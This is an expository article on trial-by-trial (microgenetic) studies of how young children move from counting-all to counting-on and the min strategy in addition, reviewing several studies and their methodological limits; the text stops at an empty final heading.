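# How children discover new problem-solving strategies: trial-by-trial studies and what they suggest about sudden jumps in model training

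## How trial-by-trial studies record a change of strategy

Children who are learning to add change their methods in a fairly regular order. A five-year-old asked to add two and five may hold up two fingers, then five more, and count all seven from one. Some weeks later, the same child may start from the larger number and count "5, 6, 7." A teacher who tests the class in autumn and spring will notice the difference, but will find it harder to tell whether the child discovered the new method in one moment or developed it through smaller changes that nobody was watching for.

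Since the 1980s, a number of psychologists have studied how children change strategies by giving individual children the same kind of problem day after day and recording the method used on each one. This lets them find the first problem on which a child used a new method and examine the problems just before and after it. The records also bear on whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly, in arithmetic or elsewhere, have been developing for a long time. People who train artificial neural networks face a similar question, because a network's score can stay almost flat for a long stretch of training and then rise quickly.

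### Strategies and microgenetic studies

A strategy is the procedure a solver uses when a problem can be solved in more than one way, as small additions can. The table shows what an observer might hear from a child adding 2 + 5, where 2 and 5 are the addends.

| Strategy | Heard for 2 + 5 | Number of counts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting-all: count out each addend, then the whole set | "1, 2"; "1, 2, 3, 4, 5"; "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 14 |
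| Shortcut sum: count both addends in one run from one | "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 7 |
| Counting-on from the first addend | "2 … 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 5 |
| Min strategy: counting-on from the larger addend | "5 … 6, 7" | 2 |
| Retrieval from memory | "7" | 0 |

Brock and Taber's review of work in science education, *The application of the microgenetic method to studies of learning*, uses Pressley and colleagues' narrower definition of a strategy as something the learner could in principle be conscious of and control. The wider definition suits arithmetic better, since children sometimes use a strategy before they can say they are using it.

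*The microgenetic method* (Siegler and Crowley, 1991) gives the definition of a microgenetic study that later work repeats. Observations of individuals must cover the whole change, from its beginning until behaviour is fairly stable again, and must be frequent relative to the speed of the change. Researchers must also analyse the behaviour trial by trial to infer the processes that produced the change.

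How often researchers need to observe children depends on how quickly the change happens. Brock and Taber suggest that weekly interviews would count as dense if a change of concept takes many months, but a child who moves from counting-all to the min strategy within a month needs several sessions a week. Yearly testing is far too infrequent. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026), a study of intellectual development, concludes that even three annual measurements are too few to capture how change occurs during intensive learning. Siegler and Crowley conceded that dense observation often takes a great deal of time and effort, but argued that it gives researchers information about short-lived transitional strategies that they could not otherwise get.

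The name "microgenetic method" goes back to Heinz Werner, who wrote in 1956 of the "microgenesis" of a perception, thought or act as it unfolds over seconds or days. "Genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes. *The microgenetic method – time for change?* (Flynn, Pine and Lewis, 2006) also traces the method to Lev Vygotsky, who held that research should follow a thing through all its changes because "it is only in movement that a body shows what it is".

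### Reading a strategy off a single trial

A trial is one problem given to one child. Researchers film and time each trial, and in many studies they ask the child right after the answer how they worked it out. The child's reply is called the strategy report.

In *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026) filmed 207 Swiss children every six months from the age of four and a half to seven and a half. Their coders recorded counting-all (which the paper calls "modeling") when a child raised fingers for both addends and then counted all of them, the shortcut sum ("concrete counting-on") when the child counted both addends in one continuous count, and counting-on when the child showed only one addend on the fingers. They coded a trial as "other" if the child hid their hands or barely moved them. An independent rater recoded 1,204 of the observations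 and agreed on the strategy in 95% of them.

Watching children's fingers soon stops being enough to identify their strategy, though. Even at four and a half, children who counted on their fingers at least once answered 51% of the additions without visibly doing so, and at seven and a half they answered 80% that way. A child who sits still and says "seven" may have remembered the answer, counted silently up from five, or guessed. Guessing is a plausible explanation at the youngest age, when only 38% of these answers were right.

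The strategy report helps with such trials, but a young child may forget what they did or say what an adult seems to want. When the child counts aloud, researchers can compare the report with the behaviour on the same trial, and the two do not always match. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) mentions children who said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger addend. In such cases, researchers have to give more weight to the audible counting.

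Researchers can use solution times to check many of the children's reports at once. A child who uses the min strategy counts up from the larger addend by the smaller one, so 2 + 5 and 2 + 9 should take about equally long, and 4 + 5 longer. If the reports are accurate, solution times should fit this pattern on trials where children say they used the min strategy, and fit it poorly on other trials. Siegler had found this in an experiment with kindergarteners, first graders and second graders, published in 1987. The smaller addend accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times on trials with a min report, and for less than 40% on trials for each of the other reported strategies.

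That is good evidence that the reports are accurate overall, but any one of them could be wrong. If a child first uses the min strategy silently, with still hands, and then describes it wrongly, the record will not include that first use. The term "discovery trial" therefore means the first trial on which an observer sees a given learner use a given strategy, though the learner may have used it earlier.

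### What averages hide

Siegler's 1987 experiment, reported in *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, also tested the min model, which had dominated research on early addition for about fifteen years. According to this model, associated with Groen and Parkman (1972), first and second graders consistently add by counting up from the larger addend. Their solution times should therefore rise in a straight line with the smaller addend. Earlier studies had found this pattern in Europe and North America, in standard and special education, and for both groups and individual children. Siegler found it too when he averaged his data over all trials. But the children reported five different strategies, most of them reported using at least three, and they reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

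A simple calculation helps explain why a wrong model fitted so well. Suppose each count takes one second, children use the min strategy on 36% of trials whatever the problem, and the time on all other trials doesn't depend on the smaller addend. The average time will still rise in a straight line, by 0.36 seconds for each extra unit in the smaller addend. A researcher who trusted that line would conclude that every child counts up from the larger number, at nearly three times their actual speed.

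Averaging over children creates a different problem, because it can make sudden switches look gradual. Suppose ten children each solve a hundred additions. Each child starts with counting-all, then switches to the min strategy and never goes back. The first child switches on trial 10, the second on trial 20, and so on until the last switches on trial 100. The share of children using the min strategy then rises steadily from zero to 100%, and the curve looks like gradual learning although no child learned gradually. With a thousand children and evenly scattered switches, the curve would be smooth instead of stepped.

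Ten other children might all change gradually at the same rate, each using the min strategy on about 10% of problems after trial 10, 20% after trial 20, and so on. Their group curve would match that of the children who switched abruptly, but the individual records would differ. If the researcher numbers each child's trials from that child's first use of the min strategy, the children who switched abruptly go from 0 to 100% in a single trial, while those who changed gradually still show a slow rise.

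Flynn and colleagues describe a study by Schlagmüller and Schneider (2002), who asked children aged 8 to 12 to memorise twenty picture cards in each of nine sessions over eleven weeks. The cards were easier to remember when sorted into categories such as animals and vehicles. Observed week by week, the children jumped from random arrangements to nearly perfect sorting, although psychologists had assumed that sorting develops gradually with age.

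Too few observations can make gradual change look abrupt. Brock and Taber cite work by Adolph and colleagues (2008) on infants' motor skills, in which development looked like a series of stages when observations were thinned out, but denser sampling did not confirm those stages. Neither a smooth group curve nor a jump between two widely spaced tests is strong evidence of how abruptly individuals change.

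### Overlapping waves

In Siegler's overlapping waves model, a child knows several strategies at any one time. Some are becoming more frequent, others are fading, and now and then a new one appears. Textbooks often draw development instead as a staircase, with children on one step at one age and on the next step later. In *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*, Lautrey (2018) offers a reason why the older staircase picture lasted so long. Piaget's school and the nativists who came after it disagreed about where the structures of thought come from, but both were looking for structures common to all children. Neither was interested in differences between children, or within one child from day to day, and researchers averaged them away.

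At least for addition, the mixture of strategies is far from random. Siegler notes that kindergarteners and first graders use the min strategy much more often on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they more often count from one. The min strategy reduces the number of counts from ten to one on 9 + 1, but only from ten to five on 5 + 5, and young children are slower and make more errors on each count when they start from an arbitrary number than when they start from one. A child who knows both strategies therefore has some reason to keep both.

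The Swiss film data are roughly wave-shaped. The figures below are percentages of the additions solved by children who used their fingers at least once in the session.

| Strategy | Age 4½ | Age 5½ | Age 6½ | Age 7½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting-all on fingers | 21 | 29 | 20 | 4 |
| Shortcut sum on fingers | 12 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Counting-on with fingers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Other finger use | 15 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
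| No visible finger use | 51 | 49 | 62 | 80 |

Like any averages, these group figures may misrepresent individual children, but the individual records partly support them. At the age of six, 43 of the 112 finger counters used more than one of the three named finger strategies within a single session. Some of the change comes from the problems. Children who did well on small additions went on to a harder set, with one addend above 5, and counting-on became more frequent only on this set. The six-month gaps between sessions also make it hard to tell the order in which strategies appeared. Among the children who at some point used all three strategies, 21 first used counting-all and the shortcut sum in the same session, so it is unknown which came first.

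In *Children's Arithmetic Strategy Use and Strategy Change*, Sievert, Hickendorff and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,947 German pupils who solved the same five problems, among them 381 − 99 and 702 − 698, at the end of Grade 3 and again at the end of Grade 4. Coders identified the strategies from the pupils' written work. Overall use of the column method taught in school barely changed, from 55.7% of solutions in Grade 3 to 55.0% in Grade 4. The researchers also grouped pupils by their pattern of strategies across all five problems. The share who used the column method on nearly every problem fell from 47.6% to 38.7%, while the share who combined it with mental arithmetic, choosing partly according to the problem, rose from 17.1% to 29.3%. Slightly more than half of the pupils changed pattern between the two grades.

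This supports Siegler's point about how much a stable average can conceal. It gives weaker support to his claim that strategies coexist, since nearly three quarters of the third graders belonged to a group that relied on one recorded method for almost every problem. That figure probably understates the variety in their methods, because there were only five problems and "mental computation" covered whatever a pupil did without writing anything down. Still, some children do seem to stick to a favourite method in some periods, and Siegler's wave model should allow for this.

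If the waves are a fair description, "sudden" can refer either to a strategy's first use, which is abrupt by definition, or to how quickly the strategy takes over. The two are easy to confuse, but a child may use a new method once and then go back to the old one for weeks.

### Objections to the method

Giving a child the same kind of problem day after day also teaches the child, so the sessions may cause the change they record. Flynn and colleagues list practice effects, boredom and the loss of participants among the method's difficulties. They suggest using a control group to estimate how much of the change comes from the procedure and how much from development. Some psychologists consider speeding up change the purpose of the method. Brock and Taber cite Catán (1986), for whom a defining feature of the method was that it produced in a short period a change that would ordinarily take much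 longer.

On that view, the control group shows only that the sessions worked, not whether the change took the course it would have taken at home or in class. Kuhn (1995), in *Microgenetic Study of Change*, thought that this depended on unanswered questions, such as whether children can change in this way only at certain transitional periods and whether a change in one domain carries over to others. This seems to be the most serious of the objections, and control groups do not settle it.

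Strategy reports raise another problem, because having to explain something can help a child understand it. In a study by Pine and Messer (2000), summarised by Flynn and colleagues, children watched an adult solve balance problems that they could not solve themselves. Half of those who only watched failed to improve, compared with 30% of those who also tried to explain what the adult had done. Describing one's own method is not the same as explaining someone else's, but the question "how did you do that?" is still unlikely to be neutral. It may well speed up the whole process, but it is less likely to determine when a discovery happens. Children hear the question after every trial, so it doesn't explain why a new strategy appears on trial 80 instead of trial 40.

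A strategy that appears new may be an old one the child had not happened to use. Brock and Taber regard this as a central difficulty in studies of scientific concepts, where a student may know a principle but not think of it in a given context. Strategies are easier to tell apart than concepts, and a long record before the discovery trial makes this mistake less likely. Suppose a child already uses the min strategy on 5% of trials, and each trial is independent. A pretest of 10 trials will miss the strategy about 60% of the time, but a pretest of 60 trials will miss it only about 5% of the time.

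Trial-by-trial studies usually have small samples. In the roughly thirty science-education studies that Brock and Taber collected, the average number of participants was 25 and the most common number was 15. Chinn (2006) objected that some such studies are too small for statistical analysis and should not count as microgenetic. Siegler has advised studying fewer children over more sessions each. At the extreme, Robinson and Mervis (1998) followed a single child through more than 300 sessions. This approach gives a precise picture of one learner but doesn't show how common that learner's path is, which can only be established by repeating the work with other children and other tasks.

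*Learning in Waves* (Bower, 2001), a magazine article, reports Siegler's summary of about fifty microgenetic studies from the preceding decade. He concluded that learning was usually gradual, and that children returned to older methods after discovering a better one. They discovered new strategies while succeeding as well as while failing, and they drew on intuitive knowledge as they learned. Those who tried several strategies, even wrong ones, often learned more than those who kept to one or two correct ones. Siegler is the method's best-known advocate, and Bower adds that it was still uncertain how well such studies reflect the way children learn outside the laboratory.

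## Counting-on discovered during eleven weeks of practice

Children learn counting-all at school, but they appear to invent the min strategy themselves, usually at age five or six. In *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (1991), Jones and VanLehn considered the best evidence for this to be a study by Siegler and Jenkins, published in 1989 as the book *How Children Discover New Strategies*.

### The children and the sessions

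Siegler and Jenkins pretested four- and five-year-olds and kept those who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy. Earlier work suggested that even four-year-olds could learn it with a great deal of addition practice, so the researchers gave them that practice. An experimenter read out one problem at a time, and the child solved it in any way they liked. The experimenter then asked how the child had got the answer, said whether it was right, and gave a gold star if it was. The researchers used the videotapes and the children's explanations to sort the trials into eight strategies. Four involved counting, and the rest were ways of recognising or guessing the answer.

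Nobody showed the children a new method during the sessions. As far as Siegler and Jenkins could find out, the only teaching the children received in those weeks was ordinary school instruction in counting-all. The researchers could not see what parents or older siblings did at home, but Jones and VanLehn concluded from the tapes that the children probably discovered counting-on during the sessions.

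Accounts of the schedule differ. Jones and VanLehn describe weekly interviews over eleven weeks with about 15 problems in each, or about 165 per child. Siegler, writing in 1988 while the study was still running, described seven problems a day for about thirty sessions, or about 210 per child. Thirty sessions in eleven weeks would be nearly three a week, so the two accounts are consistent on the length of the study but not on how often the children came. Siegler's figure is probably more reliable, since he was running the sessions. He also gave the number of children as nine, while later accounts give eight, but the number who found the min strategy is seven in all of them.

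Most of the problems were easy. Giles, Perfors and Mollica, who reused the problem set to train a computer model in *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, report that the first 60 problems had both addends no larger than 5. Of the later problems, 67% were of the same kind, 26% had addends up to 10, and 7% were "challenge" problems such as 3 + 22. According to Jones and VanLehn, the challenge problems began in the eighth week.

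### Four ways of adding 2 + 5

In counting-all, a child who adds 2 + 5 on the fingers counts every finger twice, first hand by hand and then all together. With the shortcut sum, the child says "1, 2" for the first hand and continues "3, 4, 5, 6, 7" while raising five fingers on the other. This halves the counting but makes it harder to know when to stop, because the child has to stop at five fingers on the second hand while saying "seven". In counting-all, the words always match the fingers on each hand. Jones and VanLehn suspected that the mismatch causes errors, which would be more likely when the larger addend is on the second hand because the mismatch lasts longer.

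That might explain why Siegler and Jenkins saw some children still count from one but begin with the larger addend. For 2 + 5, these children counted "1, 2, 3, 4, 5", then "6, 7". This takes as many counts as the ordinary shortcut sum, but the awkward part, counting the second addend, is two counts long instead of five.

In counting-on, the child names the starting addend, whether it is the first or the larger one, instead of counting it out. The child has to accept that saying a number can stand in for counting up to it, one of the component skills the next section covers.

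Jones and VanLehn divide the move from counting-all to the min strategy into three independent changes. The table shows which changes each procedure includes.

| Procedure | Counts the second addend and the total in one run | Begins with the larger addend | Names one addend instead of counting it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting-all | no | no | no |
| Shortcut sum | yes | no | no |
| Shortcut sum from the larger addend | yes | yes | no |
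| Counting-on from the first addend | yes | no | yes |
| Min strategy | yes | yes | yes |

All eight children discovered the shortcut sum. Only one child counted on from the first addend, on six trials, all after that child had already used the min strategy. Giles and colleagues nevertheless present counting-on from the first addend as the third of four stages, between the shortcut sum and the min strategy, and cite Siegler and Jenkins for the sequence. The counts don't directly support that sequence. If children do pass through an intermediate procedure, the shortcut sum from the larger addend seems as good a candidate.

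### The first uses of the min strategy

The seven discoveries came at very different times. According to Siegler, some children discovered the min strategy within the first five sessions and others only between the 25th and the 30th, although all had seen the same kind of problem from the start.

Jones and VanLehn quote the book's list of the problems on which the children first used the strategy: 2 + 5, 4 + 1, 3 + 1, 1 + 24, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3. Siegler and Jenkins saw nothing notable that set these problems apart from the others. Some of the children had already solved the same problem correctly in an earlier session using an older method. Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, later described this as common across several studies.

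The list has six problems for seven children. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, report that 71% of the discoveries in the original study came on problems with two small addends, 14.5% on problems with one larger addend and 14.5% on challenge problems. For seven discoveries, that means five, one and one. Five of the six listed problems have two small addends and the sixth, 1 + 24, is a challenge problem, so the missing one presumably had an addend between 6 and 9.

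This also clears up a contradiction in Jones and VanLehn's paper. They write that no child first used the min strategy on a challenge problem. But the list they quote includes 1 + 24, which is the same sort of problem as 23 + 1, their example of a problem designed to defeat counting-all. It looks as though one of the seven children did discover the strategy on a challenge problem.

In four of the six problems on the list (4 + 1, 3 + 1, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3), the larger addend comes first, so a child who says "4 … 5" for 4 + 1 may have chosen the larger number or may have started from the first one. Only 2 + 5 and 1 + 24 required the child to reverse the order. The researchers could check what each child did on later problems with the smaller number first. They saw only one child count on from a smaller first addend, so most of the seven probably did choose the larger one. Still, a child could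 have counted on from the first addend for a few trials without anyone being able to tell, and on those trials the order that Giles and colleagues propose could be right.

### Hesitation without an impasse

In several computer models of learning at the time, the program learned when it reached an impasse, a point at which none of its methods would achieve the current goal. It found a way out and stored the result so that it could avoid or handle similar impasses later. If children learn to add in this way, they should discover the min strategy when counting-all fails. Siegler and Jenkins therefore examined errors and solution times around each discovery.

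The error rates showed no sign of an impasse, since the problems around the discoveries were not especially difficult for the children. The solution times are harder to interpret, because children took longer than usual on the discovery trial and on the problems immediately before it.

A child is likely to be slow when using a strategy for the first time, but this explains only the discovery trial, not the slow trials before it. On those trials, the child may have been wavering between two ways of counting, or may have noticed partway through a count that some of it was unnecessary. The child may also have silently tried the new strategy a trial or two earlier, so that the recorded discovery trial comes slightly late. An impasse in the strict sense seems the least likely explanation, because a child who can count on their fingers can already solve 3 + 1.

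Siegler and Jenkins reconciled their results with the impasse theories by distinguishing two kinds of strategy change. When a new strategy mainly produces different answers, as when a child corrects a faulty procedure, an impasse may often prompt the change. When it produces the same answers with less effort, or in a way the child finds more pleasing, the change may typically have other causes. Moving from counting-all to the min strategy is a change of the second kind. The gold stars fit this account. A child earned one for any right answer, however many counts it took, so on small problems the child could already solve, the min strategy could save effort but not earn more stars.

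It is unclear how the children avoided bad shortcuts, since many ways of shortening counting-all give wrong answers. On 2 + 5, for example, a child could count out the five twice and say "ten", or say "5" and count up five more. According to the book, no child adopted a strategy that suggested a misunderstanding of what addition is for. Like the children, *SCADS*, a 1998 computer simulation of children's addition, was built to avoid such strategies and to make its discoveries without trial and error.

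One explanation is that the children already understood that each addend has to go into the total exactly once, so they never considered a procedure that broke this rule. Jones and VanLehn offered a simpler one. Their program had no explicit principles of addition and occasionally tried steps that would have led to a wrong answer. It avoided bad strategies only because the user told it when a step had failed. The children were also told after every trial whether they were right.

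Feedback of this kind can stop a child from keeping a bad strategy, but only after the child has tried it. If the children had learned as the program did, some one-off attempts at faulty shortcuts should have turned up on the tapes. The researchers could have missed a few silent attempts, but the children counted aloud or on their fingers often enough that a habit of trying bad strategies would probably have been visible. On balance, the evidence suggests that the children had some understanding of what a correct procedure must do.

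### From first use to regular use

After first using the min strategy, children used it only occasionally. Before the challenge problems began, they used it on 15% of the trials on which they counted at all. For a child who counted on half of the seven problems in a session, that would be about one use every two sessions.

Then the experimenter introduced problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23. Counting-all on 2 + 23 takes 50 counts, and a child doesn't have enough fingers for it. The shortcut sum takes 25 counts and the min strategy takes two. Within two sessions, the children were using the min strategy on 65% of counting trials. They kept this up after the experimenter went back to more ordinary problems such as 7 + 4, so they were not reserving the strategy for large numbers.

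These percentages combine all the children, so a rise from 15% to 65% could mean that every child used the strategy more often, or that a few switched to it almost completely. In either case, the strategy's first use and its spread were separate events. Children usually first used it on easy problems, for no visible reason, and it spread when the old methods became very laborious.

Whether the challenge problems also helped children discover the strategy is less clear. Siegler reported in 1988 that they strongly promoted both discovery and use. Jones and VanLehn, drawing on the finished book, say that they increased use only among children who already had the strategy. Only one child's first use came on a challenge problem, which seems to favour Jones and VanLehn's account. But the challenge problems could have prepared a discovery that came a few days later on an easier problem. If the thirty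 sessions were evenly spread, the eighth week began around session 20, so the children who discovered the strategy between sessions 25 and 30 had all met challenge problems by then. They had also had more practice than the early discoverers. Without a comparison group of children who never saw a challenge problem, there is no way to separate the effect of the challenge problems from that of practice.

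The count of first uses does not help much either, because even a large effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose that 7% of the problems were challenge problems, and that a child was three times as likely to discover the strategy on one of these as on another problem. There would then be about a 62% chance that at most one of seven discoveries came on a challenge problem.

### Children who could explain the strategy

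Some children knew that they had done something new and could describe the min strategy on the first trial they used it. Some also saw that it was an improvement; one called it a "smart answer". Others denied using it even when the videotape showed that they had. Siegler and Jenkins found that the discoverers who seemed aware of the new strategy later used it on about 60% of the trials on which they counted, while the others used it on less than 10% of such trials.

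The natural interpretation of this big difference is that understanding a new method helps a child use it again. Jones and VanLehn suggested that a child who can explain the steps just taken will retrieve them more easily later. Such a child may also see that the strategy will work for other numbers.

There are other explanations, though. Some children may have been better at arithmetic, and so both more articulate about it and quicker to take up good methods. The researchers' coding may also exaggerate the difference. Children who denied using the min strategy when they had audibly done so probably denied it on silent trials too, where the researchers had little but the child's report to go on and would have coded some of those trials as something else. This would lower the measured use of the strategy in the group that seemed unaware of it, which could explain part of the gap between 60%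 and 10%, though probably not all of it. Each group also had only a few children, since there were seven discoverers in total.

Giles and colleagues go further and say there is no evidence that children use metacognition, or reasoning about their own strategies, when they discover a new one. They point out that children often have very little insight into their own methods. The unaware children in Siegler and Jenkins's study fit this description well, since they discovered the min strategy without being able to report it. The aware children fit it less well. A child who calls a new method smart on its first use has at least evaluated it, although this doesn't show that the evaluation came before the discovery and helped to cause it.

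### A second study with more children

Grupe and Bray ran a larger version of the study with 27 kindergartners in public schools in Birmingham, Alabama. The children were 6.1 years old on average, somewhat older than Siegler and Jenkins's group. They had two sessions a week for twelve weeks, with twelve problems in each session: six with both addends up to 5, three with one addend between 6 and 9, and three challenge problems with one addend of 10 or more. The researchers gave no instruction in addition or strategies. They gave 13 of the children forty small plastic bears to count with, expecting this to help them discover strategies sooner.

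The bears made no significant difference, and both groups seem to have found their fingers sufficient. Children who had bears used them on only 9% of trials and used their fingers on another 19%, while children without bears used their fingers on 30%.

The type of problem made more difference. Nearly 90% of the first uses of the shortcut sum, of counting aloud from one and of retrieval came on small problems. First uses of the min strategy were split exactly evenly among the three types, which resembles the scattered discoveries that Siegler and Jenkins reported. But half of the problems were small and only a quarter were challenge problems, so a first use of the min strategy was twice as likely on any given challenge problem as on any given small one. Grupe and Bray concluded that the harder problems did seem to help with the min strategy, though not with the simpler strategies.

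They also concluded that their results were further evidence that discovery doesn't require an impasse, because the children answered at least 78% of discovery trials correctly. This argument is weaker than it looks. A child who finds the min strategy because they can't do 3 + 22 by counting from one will probably still get the answer right with the new strategy, so a correct answer doesn't show that the old methods would have worked on that problem. Siegler and Jenkins had better evidence, since some of their children had already solved the same problem without the new strategy.

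The two studies also differ in how clearly a first use of the min strategy shows discovery. Siegler and Jenkins chose children who showed no sign of the strategy on a pretest. Grupe and Bray describe no pretest, and many six-year-olds already know the strategy. Children who know it tend to save it for problems where it helps most, such as 1 + 24. Some of the first uses that Grupe and Bray recorded on challenge problems may therefore have come from children who already knew the strategy but had not yet needed it in the sessions. This would make the harder problems look more helpful for discovery than they were.

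### What a handful of discoveries can establish

Several of the seven discoveries came on problems the children could already solve, which shows that children can find a new strategy without first reaching an impasse. The discovery on 1 + 24 may well have followed an impasse, but even among only seven discoveries, a single clear case without an impasse is enough to show that impasses are not necessary.

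Seven discoveries are too few, however, to establish how often impasses matter. If half of all children discovered the min strategy because they got stuck, a sample of seven would include at most one such child about 6% of the time, so even a share that large is hard to rule out.

Comparing types of problem takes many more children. Grupe and Bray did not report how many of their 27 kindergartners used the min strategy. Even if all of them did, with nine first uses on each type of problem, chance alone would put nine or fewer of them on small problems about 6% of the time. If only 18 children used it, the figure is about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference like theirs, a study with the same mix of problems would need about 70 children who discover the strategy, more than twice as many as they observed. Each child would have to come in twice a week for three months.

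## The skills that counting-on is made of

If counting on depends on abilities that develop separately, a child who counts on from five for the first time to solve an easy problem may have been acquiring them for months. Secada, Fuson and Hall looked for such abilities in *The Transition from Counting-All to Counting-On in Addition* (1983). They identified three, which they called subskills, and then taught them to children who lacked them.

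### Three component skills

Suppose an interviewer puts out a row of five dots and a row of two, covers the five with a card marked "5", and asks how many dots there are altogether. To answer by counting on, a child needs all three of these skills.

| Component skill | What the child does on 5 + 2 | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up from an arbitrary number | Starts at "5" and continues "6, 7" | Can reach "6" only by starting again from "1" |
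| Passing from the addend's value to its place in the count | Knows that a count of the hidden row would end on "5" | Wants to count the hidden row to find out |
| Starting the second addend with the next number word | Says "6" for the first visible dot | Says "1", or repeats "5" and ends on 6 |

Adults hardly notice that counting up from a number other than one is a skill, but many young children know the number words as one long string and have to start from the beginning. A later study comparing Vietnamese and French-speaking children, *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development*, tested this by asking each child to count from six different numbers between 3 and 13. A child passed a trial only by starting at the given number and saying the next four in order.

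The link between an addend's value and its place in the count reverses an idea children learn earlier, that the last word of a count tells how many things there are. Baroody and Lai (2022), in *The development and assessment of counting-based cardinal number concepts*, describe Fuson's view that the reverse idea is separate and more advanced. A child who has it and hears that there are five dots knows, without counting, that a count would end on "five". Fuson thought children also need this idea to hand over a larger number of objects on request, because they have to know in advance where to stop.

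It is harder to test separately whether a child can start the second addend with the next number word. An interviewer can ask which word goes with the first visible dot, but a child who answers "six" is already halfway through solving 5 + 2 by counting on. The "counting on" task in *Are Books Like Number Lines* has the same problem. The experimenters gave a child a starting number such as 7, laid out a row of chips, and asked the child to count up by the number of chips. With five chips the right response is "7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12", which is also how a child would solve 7 + 5 by counting on. If a test of one skill is this close to a test of counting-on itself, the children who pass will tend to be those who count on.

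### Teaching the missing skills

Secada, Fuson and Hall found first graders who had only some of the skills. When they taught the missing skills to children who counted all, most began to count on, although nobody had taught them the complete procedure. This supports the idea that counting-on is no more than its component skills, but the overlap between the skills and the strategy weakens that support. A child who learns that the hidden row ends on "five" and that the next dot is "six" has already done the first steps of counting-on and only has to continue. The teaching may therefore have given children the idea of the strategy along with the skills.

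Fuson and her colleagues later ran three experiments in which ordinary classroom teachers taught counting-on in two steps. Children first learned to count on with objects for the second addend, so that on 8 + 5 they could say "8" and then touch five counters. They then learned to count on without the objects. For this they also had to keep track of how many words they had said since "8", a skill that is not among the three. A child with counters stops when the counters run out, but a child without them has to know that "13" is the fifth word. The teachers therefore taught finger patterns that represent a number on one hand, and the children counted until the hand showed the pattern for 5.

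Most first and second graders learned both transitions, including first graders who were below average in mathematics. Many first graders then used the method on word problems without prompting, though some had to be taught to. Most extended it easily to subtraction by counting up, and second graders used it to add ten-digit numbers. The children learned these topics one to four years earlier than is usual in American schools. *Adding It Up* (2001), the National Research Council's review of research on school mathematics, concluded that teaching such procedures speeds up their use, but that teachers must explain why they work and not rely on imitation and repetition.

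These results are better evidence about how to teach counting-on than about how children discover it. Most six-year-olds can evidently learn it when a teacher breaks it down for them, but a child who works it out alone may do so differently, perhaps by first using an intermediate strategy.

### The shortcut sum as a bridge

Baroody (1987), in *The Development of Counting Strategies for Single-Digit Addition*, proposed that the shortcut sum is a bridge to counting-on. The component skills help explain why it might be. A child who solves 5 + 2 by counting "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" already starts the second addend with the next number word, but doesn't yet have to start from a number other than one or let the word "five" replace a count. The shortcut sum would therefore let children practise one of the three skills before they have the other two.

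Baroody interviewed 17 kindergartners over nine months. Many kept using counting-all with objects. Those who moved on to counting without objects most commonly began by counting everything starting with the first addend, then counted everything starting with the larger addend, and finally counted on from the larger addend. This order fits the suggestion that children reach the min strategy through a shortcut sum from the larger addend, not through counting-on from the first. Baroody also found that children did not seem to need to know that 2 + 5 and 5 + 2 have the same total before they invented strategies that ignore the order of the addends.

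Krenger and colleagues could examine the order in a much larger group of 207 Swiss children. Of the 152 children present at all seven test points, 142 used their fingers at least once. Of those 142, 57 used all three strategies (counting-all, the shortcut sum and counting-on) at some point, 54 used two, and 31 used at most one.

The researchers count 40 of the 57 children as having followed the expected path, in which the shortcut sum appears between counting-all and counting-on. The 40 include children who were first seen using two or all three strategies in the same session. Only 13 showed the three strategies in separate sessions and in the expected order. The published counts are more informative when regrouped by pairs of strategies, including the children who used only two.

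| Pair of strategies | Children who used both | First strategy seen earlier | Seen in the same session | Second strategy seen earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting-all, then shortcut sum | 81 | 27 | 32 | 22 |
| Shortcut sum, then counting-on | 65 | 50 | 13 | 2 |

The shortcut sum almost always came before counting-on. The evidence that it came after counting-all is much weaker, since a split of 27 to 22 could easily be chance. Some of the 22 children may have used counting-all before the study began or between sessions. Still, many children may start with the shortcut sum rather than progress to it from a simpler strategy.

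The order in which strategies appear also doesn't show that one helps to produce the next. Krenger and colleagues note that only a training study could show this, and that Baroody's study, in which he taught counting-all to 17 children, was inconclusive. Teaching may have affected the order too. The Swiss curriculum introduces counting-on from Grade 2, which began around the last test point, but the researchers accept that some children may have learned it earlier from teachers or parents.

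A substantial minority of children never used the shortcut sum on film. Twenty used counting-all and counting-on without it, either in that order or in the same session. Another 17 used only counting-all, and 7 used only counting-on. The researchers found no sign that children who kept to one strategy, or who used strategies in an unusual order, were weaker at arithmetic. Some of the 20 probably used the shortcut sum between sessions. Others may have skipped it. As Fuson suggested, a child who notices that counting-all involves counting the same fingers twice could drop all the recounting at once.

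Children who used the shortcut sum often got the wrong answer. At four and a half, they got 42% of problems right with it, compared with 64% with counting-all. At six and a half the figures were 47% and 73%, and a year later the gap had nearly closed. Like Jones and VanLehn, Krenger and colleagues attribute these errors to the mismatch between words and fingers when counting the second addend, and they add that keeping track of both counts puts a heavy load on working memory.

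This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. Counting-on requires the same double count of the second addend, yet children who used it were right at least 79% of the time at every age. Counting-on was rare until age six and a half, so the children who chose it were mostly older or more advanced, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

The researchers also found that less skilled children used the shortcut sum on 12% of the small additions, compared with 3% for more skilled children. But they had classed children as more skilled if they got at least eight of those same ten additions right. Any strategy that produces errors would push its users into the less skilled group, so the comparison shows little about which children choose the shortcut sum.

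The shortcut sum looks better in the later scores. Children who relied on it alone at five and a half scored 41.9 out of 46 on average two years later, compared with 36.1 for those who had relied on counting-all alone and 33.3 for those who had not used their fingers. At most eight children used only the shortcut sum, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the idea that these children had taken a harder step early and made errors at the time as a result.

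### When several skills have to work together

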